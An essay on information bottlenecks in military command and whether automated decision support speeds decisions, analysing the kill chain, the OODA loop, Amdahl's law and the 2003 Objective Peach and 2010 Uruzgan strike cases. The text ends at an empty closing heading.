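# Information bottlenecks in military command and whether automated decision support speeds up decisions

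## How information reaches a commander, and where it is held up

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Few commanders above the smallest units see much of the fighting themselves. Soldiers, aircraft, satellites and drones make observations, other people turn these into reports, and a staff (the officers who gather information and draft plans for the commander) decides what to pass on. Armed forces now collect far more information than their commanders receive, absorb or act on in time.

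Armed forces have tried two remedies for these delays. One is to improve the information people receive, with data links that let units share what they see and software that sorts information or recommends options. The other is to let machines choose within limits that people set beforehand, as some air-defence weapons already do. Advocates of both promise faster decisions and often say how much faster. The usefulness of those figures depends on which step was timed, what it was compared with, and whether the decisions were right as well as quick.

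### From the camera to the order

Suppose a drone films three trucks parked under trees beside a farm building. The footage takes the usual route, first to a ground station. An analyst there compares it with yesterday's, decides that the trucks arrived overnight and are probably rocket launchers, and writes a report with a position, a time and a description. The report then goes to the headquarters of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, where an intelligence officer plots it on a map beside everything else that came in that morning.

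If a battalion has nothing that can reach a target, such as a group of trucks, it sends a request for an aircraft up the chain of command. In *The Input-Output Problem*, U.S. Army officers Zelaya and Keeley (2020) count at least six tiers of leadership between a battalion and the joint headquarters, which commands units from all the services. Each tier weighs the requests from below while preparing its own.

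As information moves up to the commander, a staff makes a plan. It compares courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, such as bombing the trucks now or waiting until they leave the farm. It also carries out target validation, which means checking that a proposed target still matches the records and that the force may lawfully strike it. For example, the staff may check whether anyone lives in the farm building. The officer with authority over the strike then approves the plan, refuses it or sends it back. If the officer approves, an aircrew receives the order and strikes, and someone studies new footage to see what the bombs hit.

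The kill chain is the military term for the whole process of finding a target, striking it and checking the result. For targets that turn up at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) and the U.S. Army's targeting manual both divide it into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where the target is), track, target, engage and assess. Nearly all the headquarters work in the truck example falls under the "target" step.

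Planned air strikes are slow to arrange. Zelaya and Keeley describe a request process that generally works 96 hours ahead of the operation. Commanders therefore keep a separate category for urgent targets. The U.S. Air Force, in *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, defines time-sensitive targets as those the joint commander has validated as needing an immediate response, either because they are valuable and fleeting or because they endanger friendly forces.

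The sighting also changes as it is passed on. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual on the subject, distinguishes four classes of information. Raw data are the signals from the sensor, and processed data are those signals in readable form, here the picture on the analyst's screen. Knowledge is what the analyst adds by judging and comparing, here that the trucks are probably launchers and have been there since last night. Understanding comes when a commander sees what the launchers are for, perhaps an attack on the bridge that the battalion means to cross tomorrow. Each person who handles the report delays it a little and, by reading it differently, distorts it a little. The chapter adds that people who watch an event have a feel for how doubtful the picture is, which people who hear of it second-hand usually lack. As the truck report passes through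 six headquarters, the word "probably" is therefore the part most likely to be lost.

Much of the military's interest in speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975 and then developed a set of briefings that Air University Press published long after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Boyd pictured each side in a fight as repeating a loop in which it observes, orients itself (works out what the observation means), decides and acts, which changes the situation. In the Marine Corps's version, the side that goes round faster gains more with every turn, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed. Readers have often reduced this to a rule that the shorter loop wins, partly because Boyd was still describing four steps in a line as late as 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the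 OODA Loop*. His later diagram adds feedback into observation and "implicit guidance" running from orientation straight to action, so that a well-trained crew can act without a separate moment of decision. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, considers orientation the most important part, because experience and culture shape what a commander notices in the first place. He also reports the standard complaints that the loop is too simple, lacks firm empirical support and has little to offer outside air combat. The last is a fair concern when applying the loop to a headquarters of several hundred people. Even on Boyd's terms, though, a staff gains nothing by deciding ten minutes sooner if it has mistaken farm trucks for launchers.

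### Five hold-ups

A bottleneck is the step that limits how soon, or how often, the whole process can produce a decision. In the truck example, it could be almost any step. It helps to distinguish five kinds of hold-up, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

Information can go up the chain of command without reaching nearby units that need it. An analyst's report about a group of trucks, for example, may go up towards the joint headquarters while an infantry company camped two kilometres from the trucks never hears about them. The Marine Corps associates this pattern with what it calls detailed command and control, in which information flows up the chain, orders flow down, and little passes between units at the same level. Commanders have long partly avoided the problem by using a "directed telescope", a trusted officer or sensor that reports straight to them and skips the levels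 between. This doesn't help the infantry company, and clumsy use damages trust, since subordinates can feel that someone is checking up on them.

The data may also exist in a system that the planners cannot open. Dubaz (2016), an American captain, wrote that the small Civil Affairs community, whose troops deal with local people and officials, used at least seven information systems, many of which competed with each other and could not exchange data. He added that the intelligence community had hundreds. A Civil Affairs team might, for example, have correctly noted last month that the farm building is a clinic, but nobody on the targeting staff can see the note. The strike may then go ahead on time, but against the wrong place. An unconnected database is also at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

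Information can also be held up because there is too much of it. An analyst with a dozen video feeds may be watching the third screen while the trucks are on the ninth. Zelaya and Keeley compare the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer system with more traffic than it can handle, except that in their view the U.S. military does this to itself. They cite a forecast that the "digital universe" would pass 40 billion terabytes by 2020, but that figure covers the whole world's data and is weak evidence of how much any one staff has to read. Their account of target requests is more persuasive. If there are six tiers of headquarters, each headquarters with three to five others beneath it, hundreds or thousands of requests can be moving through the system at once, and people sort all of them by hand. The Marine Corps had already warned in the 1990s, in *The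 Nature of Command and Control*, another chapter of the same manual, that too much information is as bad as too little and probably just as common.

Information can be misinterpreted even when it arrives promptly, in the right system, in front of someone with time to look at it. An analyst might mistake irrigation pipes in the footage for launch tubes. People fit new information to what they already believe, and those beliefs are hard to revise under the stress of combat. An analyst who has spent the week expecting launchers will tend to see them, and a second hour of footage may only reinforce the mistake. The Marine Corps also noted that an impressive display makes information look more reliable than it is. A clean symbol on a digital map doesn't show how blurry the original video was.

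A strike can be delayed even when everyone agrees on it, the plan is ready and the aircraft is close, because the officer with the authority to approve it is on another call. Total approval time includes both this kind of waiting and the time people spend reviewing the file, such as when a lawyer asks about a building, so the total alone doesn't show how long the review took. Shortening the wait doesn't make the review less careful, but shortening the review may make it much less careful.

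### Who makes the choice

The historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) is the best-known account of why armies keep running into these problems. He studied commanders from the ancient world to Vietnam and found that they were always seeking certainty about the enemy, their surroundings and their own troops. The telegraph, the radio and the helicopter each gave commanders new possibilities and new limitations, and van Creveld doubted that modern forces, even with their electronics, came any closer to certainty than their predecessors had. He argued that an organisation with less information than its task requires has only two options, which are to process more information or to rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less.

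Reducing uncertainty also takes time. While the staff checks the farm building, the trucks may drive off, leaving the commander with information about a place that no longer matters. The Marine Corps calls this tension between reducing uncertainty and acting quickly the fundamental challenge of command.

Van Creveld's division is a useful way to sort the remedies. Better data links and sorting software belong to the first kind, since they raise the amount of information a headquarters can handle. Mission command, which armies developed long before computers, is a version of the second kind. The commander gives subordinates the aim and leaves them to decide how to reach it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Prussian reformers who had lost to Napoleon at Jena. They came to see that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did,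 and the German army wrote the principle into its drill regulations in 1888. In the truck example, mission command would mean that the battalion commander already knows the aim (keep the bridge open), has an aircraft or some artillery on call, and acts without sending a request through six headquarters. The drawback is that the battalion commander may not know about the clinic either. The method also depends, as the Army acknowledges, on competent subordinates and trust, and new equipment provides neither.

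With software the same question comes up of who chooses, and three arrangements are easy to confuse.

Decision support software sorts information or recommends options, and a person makes the choice. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates several courses of action for a staff to consider. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, sees real gains in tempo, and he wants judgement to stay with the commander because much in war cannot be measured.

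In delegated choice, a machine selects and acts within limits that people set beforehand. For example, an air-defence battery that its crew has switched to automatic picks out an incoming missile and fires at it. The case for delegated choice is strongest where people are too slow. The Marine Corps accepts that some control has to happen so quickly that only computers can do it, and gives the steering of a missile in flight as its example. Delegated choice resembles mission command, in that somebody senior gives up the decision in advance. But a machine has only its limits and what its designers foresaw, while a subordinate officer can notice that the order no longer fits the situation, and German doctrine expected officers in that position to depart from it.

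Some systems propose a target for a person to approve, an arrangement that falls between decision support and delegated choice. On paper it is decision support, because nothing happens without the person. Whether it is in practice depends on what the person can see and how long they have. An approver who sees only a position, the label "launcher" and a high score, and who has a minute and no access to the footage, can do little except agree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes agreement even more likely. If the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it in time, the choice has been delegated and the person has only a veto, since a strike follows if nobody acts. Johnson expects the line between machines that analyse and people who judge to blur as armies adopt these tools. His argument is theoretical, but this kind of approval shows how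 it could happen.

### What a faster step is worth

When steps follow one another, the total time is their sum:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

If software makes one step s times as fast, that step shrinks from t to t/s, and the whole process saves

t − t/s = t(1 − 1/s).

The software can save at most t, however good it is. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the trucks, using invented times in minutes.

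| Step (invented example) | Before | Faster planning | Shorter waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst identifies the trucks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Report reaches the battalion's map | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Request passes up the chain | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Staff makes the plan | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Officer approves | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Order reaches the aircrew | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 102 | 90 |

In the third column, planning is ten times as fast, but the strike comes only 15 per cent sooner. If planning took no time, the total would be 100 minutes, whereas halving the two slowest steps and leaving planning unchanged would bring it down to 90. The figure that matters to the aircrew is latency, the time from an observation to the action taken on it, which includes every step. Dividing the work into more steps (one American planning model has thirteen) makes it easier to find a single step with a large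 gain to report.

The step times add up to the total only when each step waits for the one before. If the staff starts planning as soon as the request sets off up the chain, the two steps together take only as long as the slower one, 30 minutes, and the total falls from 120 to 100 without any new software. Cutting planning from 20 minutes to 2 would then leave the total at 100, because the plan would just be ready earlier. If planning still takes 20 minutes and the time for passing the request up is halved to 15, the total falls to 90. Planning is then the slower step, so speeding it up can save time again, but at most another 5 minutes. The value of speeding up one step can therefore change when another step gets faster.

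According to Zelaya and Keeley, a unit that plans in sequence takes too long and misses the window for requesting support, while a unit that plans in parallel cuts corners and works from assumptions. Because the window is fixed, saving an hour greatly helps a unit that would have missed the deadline by an hour, but does nothing for a unit with five hours to spare. Zelaya and Keeley propose that software could halve planning time at every level and so bring every level inside the window. They may be right, but they ran no trial. Their evidence is that computers are quick at other tasks, such as spotting card fraud in 10 milliseconds, and they attribute much of the delay to the tiers of command and the fixed cycle.

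Approvers also send plans back, but in the invented example hasty software still saves time overall. If the approver returns a two-minute plan, the second attempt takes 32 minutes, 2 for planning and 30 for approval. Even if half of all plans came back once, the average would be 118 minutes, just under the original 120. The danger is that the approver lets a bad plan through, which measuring the time taken would not reveal.

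Throughput, the number of decisions or targets a process completes in a given time, is separate from how long each one takes. If each step in the table has its own team working on one target at a time, the process produces a strike every 30 minutes once every team is busy, because the slowest steps take 30 minutes each. Each strike still takes 120 minutes from sighting to order. Faster planning would leave the rate at two strikes an hour. Halving the time taken by the two slowest steps would raise it to three, because the longest steps would then take 20 minutes. A force can therefore correctly report that it strikes more targets a day even though each target takes as long as before, or that it handles an urgent target sooner even though its daily total has not changed.

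Software that finds targets faster may only lengthen the queue for approval if the number of people checking them stays the same. If approvers can check ten targets an hour, at six minutes each, and new software raises nominations from eight an hour to thirty, the queue grows by twenty targets an hour. After five hours a hundred are waiting, and the next target will wait ten hours for its check, by which time it may have moved. If the commander insists on clearing all thirty every hour, each check shrinks to two minutes. Approvers then have less time to find out who is in a building, and automation bias, the tendency to trust the software too readily, does most harm under these conditions. The staff could instead let the software rank the thirty and check only the top ten, which works well if the ranking is good but means that no person looks at the other twenty. The force could also train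 more approvers, since three teams could clear thirty an hour and still spend six minutes on each target.

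## Iraq, 2003: front-line units that could not see what headquarters saw

On 2 April 2003, two weeks into the American-led invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Army battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, at a place the Army called Objective Peach. That night an Iraqi armoured brigade, which nobody had warned Marcone about, tried to take the bridge back. His battalion belonged to the 1st Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, and the division answered to a larger headquarters, V Corps. Those headquarters had reports from radar aircraft and drones, and satellite radios that his battalion lacked. There is good evidence that they had trouble passing information to battalions, but much less evidence that they saw this brigade coming.

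### The night at the bridge

According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *On Point*, the Army's history of the campaign, Marcone's scouts ran into more Iraqi infantry on the near side of the river than they could beat. He sent in tanks, and by 15:00 the battalion held the west bank. Engineers then crossed in inflatable boats to disarm the explosives on the bridge. The Iraqis fired the charges at 16:15, but one of the two spans stayed usable, and three companies were soon across. Perhaps 200 heavy shells then fell within minutes on the company covering the crossing from the near bank, scarring every vehicle but hurting nobody. The brigade couldn't fire back because it had pointed the radar that locates enemy guns in another direction.

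Another brigade was meant to cross the bridge that evening, but it had bogged down among canals and soft ground east of the city of Karbala. Marcone therefore had to hold the crossing overnight, with a second battalion on the southern part of the line. The Army's historians say he received a report that one battalion of Republican Guard commandos would attack. Marcone remembered it as a warning about a whole commando brigade coming from Baghdad's airport, in *lt. col. ernest 'rock' marcone*, an interview published in 2004 by the American documentary series Frontline. He called the warning the best piece of intelligence he received in the war. In response, he put two companies on the northern approach, where men on foot could creep up through broken country, and a tank company at a road junction about five kilometres to the east.

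The commandos did come from the north, but the 10th Armoured Brigade of the Republican Guard's Medina Division attacked as well, starting at about 03:00 with a company of tanks and roughly fifty armoured personnel carriers. Its first rush failed and its commander died in one of the leading tanks. The brigade then moved round to the east and attacked the road junction, where Marcone's company had ten tanks and four Bradley fighting vehicles. By 05:30 the company, with artillery and aircraft, had destroyed 15 tanks and 30 carriers. Marcone told Frontline that his men had not realised how big the attacking force was, and that the captain at the junction never asked for reinforcements.

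The two accounts disagree about the total. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reports a commando battalion and "perhaps two brigades" of Republican Guards, while Marcone counts two brigades including the commandos. The force that came down the road was probably smaller than "brigade" suggests, since one company of tanks and two company-sized columns of carriers amount to about a battalion, and a full armoured brigade normally has several.

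### What the headquarters knew

On 3 April V Corps judged that the Medina Division, which had started the war with three brigades, was down to three battalions that could still manoeuvre. The attack at the bridge is consistent with that estimate. The corps may therefore have been about right on the division's strength and still had nothing useful to tell Marcone, who needed to know where those battalions were and which way they were heading. Neither account of the night mentions a sensor that tracked the 10th Brigade to the river.

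The headquarters also had conflicting information about Iraqi positions. Shortly before the advance past Karbala, Major John Altman, the intelligence officer of Marcone's brigade, compared the enemy positions held by the division, the corps and the land-forces headquarters above it. One level showed two Iraqi battalions in the gap beside the city, another showed one battalion west of the Euphrates and two east of it, and the third left two battalions off the map. Even if Altman had received every file at once, he would still have had to guess which was right.

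Their best-known sensor was JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar detects moving vehicles over a wide area. On 1 April the corps interpreted a JSTARS report as a large column on its western flank and feared a counterattack. It sent attack helicopters, which found no such force, and the Army's historians think the column probably never existed. That same evening JSTARS showed the 1st Marine Division a mass of vehicles leaving the city of Al Kut. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003*, aircraft sent to look found mostly civilians fleeing the fighting. As far as anyone can tell, the radar detected movement correctly both times but did not show who was moving.

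Drones could have answered that, but they were scarce. V Corps had the Hunter drone. The 3rd Infantry Division had asked for one of its own and went to war without it, as its after-action report, excerpted by the military website StrategyPage, complains. Higher headquarters' sensors did not give the division the steady coverage its commanders wanted. A drone circling over the roads east of the bridge might well have found the 10th Brigade.

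*Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, which Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues completed at the U.S. Army War College in 2005, is the fullest study of the division's networks. It credits the new systems with "widespread situational awareness", but also reports that senior officers found the intelligence picture of the enemy poorer than their training had led them to expect. Both findings can hold because most of the awareness concerned American units. Wallace, the corps commander, said that, like Napoleon, he could see all of his own forces.

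### Why so little reached the battalion

Even the intelligence that headquarters had about the enemy was unlikely to reach Marcone. The first obstacle was movement, because intelligence files travelled over the Army's field telephone and data network, which needed relay stations within sight of one another. According to Cammons and colleagues, signallers connected a brigade only when it had stopped for more than two hours, and its battalions only when the halt lasted more than eight. The All-Source Analysis System, software meant to show the enemy on a screen, relied on this network and did not work at brigade level and below for most of the offensive.

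The commanders' preference for speed made such halts rare. According to HistoryNet, on 2 April the division's commander, Major General Buford Blount, took the weak resistance around Karbala as a sign that the Iraqis were reeling, cancelled a twelve-hour rest and told the 1st Brigade to be moving again by noon. Twelve hours would have been long enough to connect Marcone's battalion. Iraqi shelling at the bridge went on until 19:00 or 20:00, so an eight-hour halt that began when it stopped would have ended between 03:00 and 04:00, when the battle was already under way.

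Distance was a separate problem. At its largest, the division's area was 230 kilometres deep and 70 wide, according to the after-action report on StrategyPage. Ordinary radios could not reach across it. Brigades and higher headquarters had satellite radio, which everyone on the channel could hear, and Wallace and Blount both relied on it heavily. Most leaders below brigade had short-range FM radios. Marcone's brigade did warn him by radio, but a spoken warning gives a commander a sentence or two instead of a map.

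Even a connected battalion would have had to wait for large files. Suppose a link carries 16,000 bits a second and an aerial photograph is five megabytes, or 40 million bits (both figures are invented). The photograph would take about 42 minutes to download, nothing else could use the link in that time, and the download might have to start again if the vehicles drove off. A text message of 120 characters would take less than a tenth of a second. Cammons and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Army's demand for bandwidth (the capacity of its links) exceeded the supply at every level of command, in places by as much as ten times.

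The process was also geared to sending information up the chain of command. One officer told the War College team that the battalions were in effect "information collection systems" for their higher headquarters, a complaint that matches what the Marine Corps calls detailed command and control. But spot reports often got no further than the battalion that received them, so any picture the division sent back down would have lacked what front-line troops had learned about the Iraqis.

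Neighbouring units had the same difficulty. On 23 March the chief intelligence analyst of the 101st Airborne Division predicted in an e-mail that the Iraqis would trap the 3rd Infantry Division in the gap beside Karbala and destroy it with rockets. He recommended a route further east. He also noted that neither he nor the 3rd Infantry Division's liaison officer in his command post had communications with that division. The failure may have done no harm, because the Iraqis had defended the gap lightly and the other brigade got stuck on the ground east of Karbala on 2 April.

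### Blue Force Tracker

One new system did work on the move. Blue Force Tracker, named for the color American forces use to mark their own side, was a computer and satellite transceiver mounted in a vehicle. It automatically sent the vehicle's position to all the others with the equipment, where it appeared as an icon on a digital map. Crews could also exchange short texts. The 4th Infantry Division had an earlier version that depended on line-of-sight radio. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Army lacked the time and money to install that version in the 3rd Infantry Division and used satellite links instead of the radio.

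The whole theatre had only about 1,200 tracker sets, usually two to a company, but they still changed what a commander could do. On 2 April Colonel David Perkins, who led the brigade that bogged down near Karbala, had units spread over four routes, all in contact with the enemy. He could see their tracks on the screen and work out when each would arrive. Marcone said the tracker helped him make better decisions more quickly.

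Friendly units are far easier to display than enemy ones because a friendly crew knows its own position and unit and has every reason to report both. The report fits in a text message and needs no interpretation, and the next message updates the position when the vehicle moves. For an Iraqi tank, somebody has to detect it, distinguish it from a farm lorry, work out which unit it belongs to and keep finding it while its crew tries to hide. Each of those steps can fail, and the result goes out of date as soon as the tank drives off. A faster satellite link would have improved only the delivery of this information.

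Tracking had limits even for American troops. A chapter in *Twenty-First Century Intelligence* quotes a senior Pentagon officer's boast that Washington could locate American troops to within ten metres, and says this may have been true in Washington but was not always true in Iraq. Commanders had to use the radio to find out what the unit behind an icon was doing. The tracker also did not solve the problem of identifying aircraft, and American Patriot missile batteries made fatal identification errors in the same war.

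Claims that the network made decisions faster rest on thin evidence. More than a year after the invasion, Cammons and colleagues interviewed more than fifty people and surveyed 1,875 officers, fewer than a third of whom replied. Officers with the new equipment said they decided faster and with more confidence than in their earlier experience. Officers in the same campaign whose units lacked it rated their own ability to respond to events as worse than before. Both groups were judging themselves from memory, and no one timed a decision. The Pentagon office responsible for promoting networked warfare sponsored the study, and Wallace was both an interview subject and one of its reviewers. The officers may well have been right, but their answers don't show which step became shorter or by how much.

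### What the missing information cost

Neither account of the counterattack mentions an American death, but the battalion ran a larger risk than it knew. Marcone had placed two companies in the north against the commandos, while the main armoured attack hit one company in the east. With better information he could have reinforced the junction before 03:00. He had a reserve ready but didn't need it.

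He could do without it partly because he had chosen his positions by studying the roads. Two main roads led to the bridge from the east, and he saw that whoever held the junction could stop vehicles from reaching the bridge quickly. He planned artillery fire and a zone for air strikes there in advance. The plan would work against any armoured force that used those roads, whatever its name or size. This is van Creveld's second remedy, arranging the task so that it needs less information.

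The opponent's weakness mattered too. American crews could see and hit the Iraqi vehicles at long range in the dark, and coalition aircraft faced no opposition in the air. Cammons and colleagues warn that the Iraqi forces were largely ineffective and never tried to disrupt the American networks, and that a more capable enemy might have produced very different results. Marcone could have lost the junction and perhaps the bridge to a full-strength brigade attacking at the same moment as the commandos. One victory therefore doesn't show that a battalion can do without such warnings.

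A faster decision aid at headquarters would probably have changed nothing that night. Marcone had to decide where to put his companies, and he had several hours to do it. Software that produced ten courses of action in a minute for the division's staff would have worked from the same estimate, which had no location for the 10th Brigade. The Army had a program that helped staffs assign enemy guns to artillery or aircraft, and officers praised it warmly. It could not help against the barrage at the bridge because no radar had located the guns.

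Approval was quick as well. On 3 April Blount radioed Wallace and asked to attack the airport immediately. Wallace thought for several seconds and agreed. Software could have cut at most a few seconds from his decision. The 1st Brigade set off shortly after 15:00 and broke through the airport wall just before 23:00, after a slow drive along narrow roads and canals and through several ambushes. Two days earlier, when the corps wanted helicopters to meet the column that JSTARS seemed to show but that probably did not exist, the first company was in the air within 45 minutes.

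## Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010: a surplus of information, misread

The 3rd Infantry Division went into Iraq without the drone it had asked for. Seven years later, in Afghanistan, a U.S. Special Forces captain had a Predator drone following three suspicious vehicles for more than three hours. Then, on the morning of 21 February 2010, he cleared two helicopters to destroy the vehicles, which were carrying civilians.

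Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the American command. His file runs to about 2,000 pages and includes 57 interviews, according to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021). The Los Angeles Times obtained the military's transcript of the drone crew's conversations and made it public in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). Holder knew of no other drone operation documented in such detail. The geographer Derek Gregory quotes both documents at length in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on his blog Geographical Imaginations.

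### Who could see the video

The captain's twelve-man team landed beside the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, at about 03:00 with some fifty Afghan police and soldiers. They were looking for a workshop that made roadside bombs, but their orders barred them from searching before 06:15. While they waited in the dark, they picked up radio messages in which Taliban fighters called for men to gather and attack.

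At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship circling overhead spotted vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, heading towards the village. The crew could see warm bodies on the infra-red cameras but could not tell men from women or children, so the gunship's commander asked the Predator's crew to look. By 05:14 he was telling the ground team that he was ready to fire. The captain held off because nobody had identified a weapon and the vehicles were still a long way from his men. Twenty minutes later the gunship ran short of fuel and left.

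The Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a text chat. The video also played on a wall at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, which was responsible for the captain's team, and at the next higher headquarters, in Bagram.

The captain had no video because he had left the portable receiver behind, thinking it impractical for a team moving on small open vehicles. Without it he could not read the analysts' chat either. He relied on an Air Force sergeant beside him, who talked to the pilots by radio. The Predator crew did not know this. The receiver might not have shown him much, since another controller told the investigators that its picture was scratchy and that sunlight turned the screen into a mirror. Losing the chat probably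 mattered more. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who commanded the Kandahar headquarters, told Gregory that his staff relied on the chat more than on their own poor picture.

Everyone watching on a screen saw only a small part of the scene, a view that a member of the Nevada team compared to looking through a soda straw. The camera operator chose to follow the lead pickup, whose passengers were all men and rode partly in the open back. The women and children were in the two vehicles behind it. The crew spent part of the night arguing about whether one of those two vehicles was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford.

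### How the reports changed

At 05:36 the analysts in Florida reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts were quicker to see children than rifles. He then radioed the captain's controller that the analysts had seen "two possible children". The analysts' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them into the record, did not include the word "possible". The pilot explained to McHale that the crew added it when they were unsure of an analyst's report.

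About three minutes later the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot told the controller that this might involve human shields, without first asking the analysts what they had seen. When the passengers stopped at dawn to pray, the camera operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

Reports of weapons became more certain as they passed from one person to the next. McHale found that in more than three and a half hours the watchers positively identified only three weapons, which may have been one weapon seen three times. Yet at 05:36 the Kandahar log, based on the captain's report, listed 43 to 55 people carrying weapons as positively identified by drone. About an hour later the lieutenant leading the helicopters described 35 to 50 Taliban and two or three trucks with heavy weapons, although nobody had seen a heavy weapon.

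The captain's request for aircraft changed in the same way. He had asked for them as a precaution, using an informal category that Special Forces had invented for such requests. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become an emergency call for troops already in a fight, and the crews took off believing that a small team was about to be overrun.

The air staff had also sent two F-15 jets, which the captain had not wanted. Shortly before 07:00, soon after the jets roared overhead, the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The captain's controller wondered whether the drivers were escaping or circling round to attack from the side. At 07:10 the lead analyst in Florida typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be outflanking anyone. The intelligence coordinator in Nevada replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never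 passed the analyst's assessment to the ground. He later told McHale that he had made the safest choice for the troops and had been unwilling to make hasty calls about the vehicles leaving.

When the convoy stopped for repairs at about 07:30, the pilot did pass on the analysts' new count of 21 men, no women and two possible children. The crew guessed that the children were in their early teens, and the analysts then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. He and the captain worked with Afghan forces that included boys of about that age. The analysts were wrong that there were no women, so the captain would have been misled about who was in the vehicles even if he had received all their messages accurately. But he would have known that trained observers thought the convoy was driving away.

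### The last hour

The night officer at Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks. He read the captain's reports and watched the video but woke nobody. He made no log entry for two hours after 05:36. His more experienced replacement took over at 07:35 and sent for the headquarters' lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops and was told they were 12.8 kilometres away and moving farther off.

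At 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton, Petit's superior at Bagram, telephoned Kandahar, where staff woke Petit to take the call. Benton made clear he wanted a strike. He believed from the video that the convoy was closing on Khod, but he had not checked a map and had missed a symbol in the corner of the screen that showed it heading south-west. Petit promised to call back. Cowan then advised him that there were not enough grounds for an air strike, because the vehicles were moving away, the video showed no sign of hostile intent and there were probably children aboard. (Cowan was less clear under questioning, and told McHale's team that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.) Another special operations unit, which had also been watching, offered helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, and Petit's staff agreed.

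The captain knew nothing of this. At 07:44 his team had intercepted a call for all fighters to come together, and he could hear gunfire from an Afghan checkpoint to the south. He concluded that the convoy was completing an encirclement and would reach him in fifteen to twenty minutes. The vehicles would have had to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour to cover 12.8 kilometres in that time, even in a straight line. For much of the night they had rarely exceeded 16, though they had sped up since. An officer at Kandahar estimated that they would arrive in 35 to 45 minutes, and the lieutenant in the helicopters estimated two hours or more.

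The rules for self-defence allowed the captain to approve the strike himself. He says he told Kandahar of his decision between 08:20 and 08:30, but the day officer there insisted that his staff would have stopped the attack if they had known. McHale could not settle the matter because his team's copies of the captain's reports ended at 06:50. It was also awkward for Kandahar to reach the captain, whose team probably kept its satellite radio off to save the batteries. The staff therefore had to type a message to the drone crew, the pilot had to radio the controller, and the captain then had to switch on a satellite phone.

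The helicopters fired at 08:46. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. Six minutes after the attack someone watching reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone reported children. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together before dawn because they thought it safer. McHale's team put the vehicles 15 kilometres from Khod when the missiles hit, but Holder gives 21.

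The number of dead is also uncertain. Elders from the victims' villages named 23, while American investigators identified 15 or 16, according to Holder. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

### What McHale found

McHale blamed both the crew and the headquarters. He wrote that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that they had ignored or played down information suggesting that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The "poorly functioning" command posts had failed to give the captain evidence and analysis showing that the convoy was not a threat. They also took twelve hours to report probable civilian deaths, which they should have reported immediately. McHale credited the captain with patience, but wrote that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". General Stanley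 McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more junior ones.

The captain had plenty of time, with nearly four hours between the first sighting and the attack. An AC-130 had been ready to fire within the first twenty minutes, so a faster decision process would have led to the same deaths sooner.

Corrections were available from people watching the same live video as the crew, but were held up before reaching the captain. He could not see the analysts' chat, and the crew, his only route to it, decided which messages to pass on. Cowan's advice did not get beyond Kandahar. Misreading did as much harm, because the crew, Benton and the captain each interpreted new evidence as signs of an attack they already expected. No software had proposed the target, so automation bias cannot explain the error.

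The rules allowed a strike if the team could identify weapons and fighting-age men and could describe the vehicles' movements as a tactical manoeuvre. Holder thinks McHale missed something more basic, which is that the people involved spent the night collecting evidence for those three points and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers. The transcript partly supports him. At 05:12, minutes after the Predator found the vehicles, the controller was already saying that they needed to be destroyed. Even the dissenting analysts wrote of the convoy "evading", which suggests fugitives more than ordinary travellers.

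But the same requirements delayed the strike for hours while the captain waited for weapons, and Cowan, applying the same rules, advised against it. McHale's report found no breach of the rules or the law of war, but it found that the attack went against the intent of McChrystal's order to reduce civilian deaths.

### Does live video slow leaders down?

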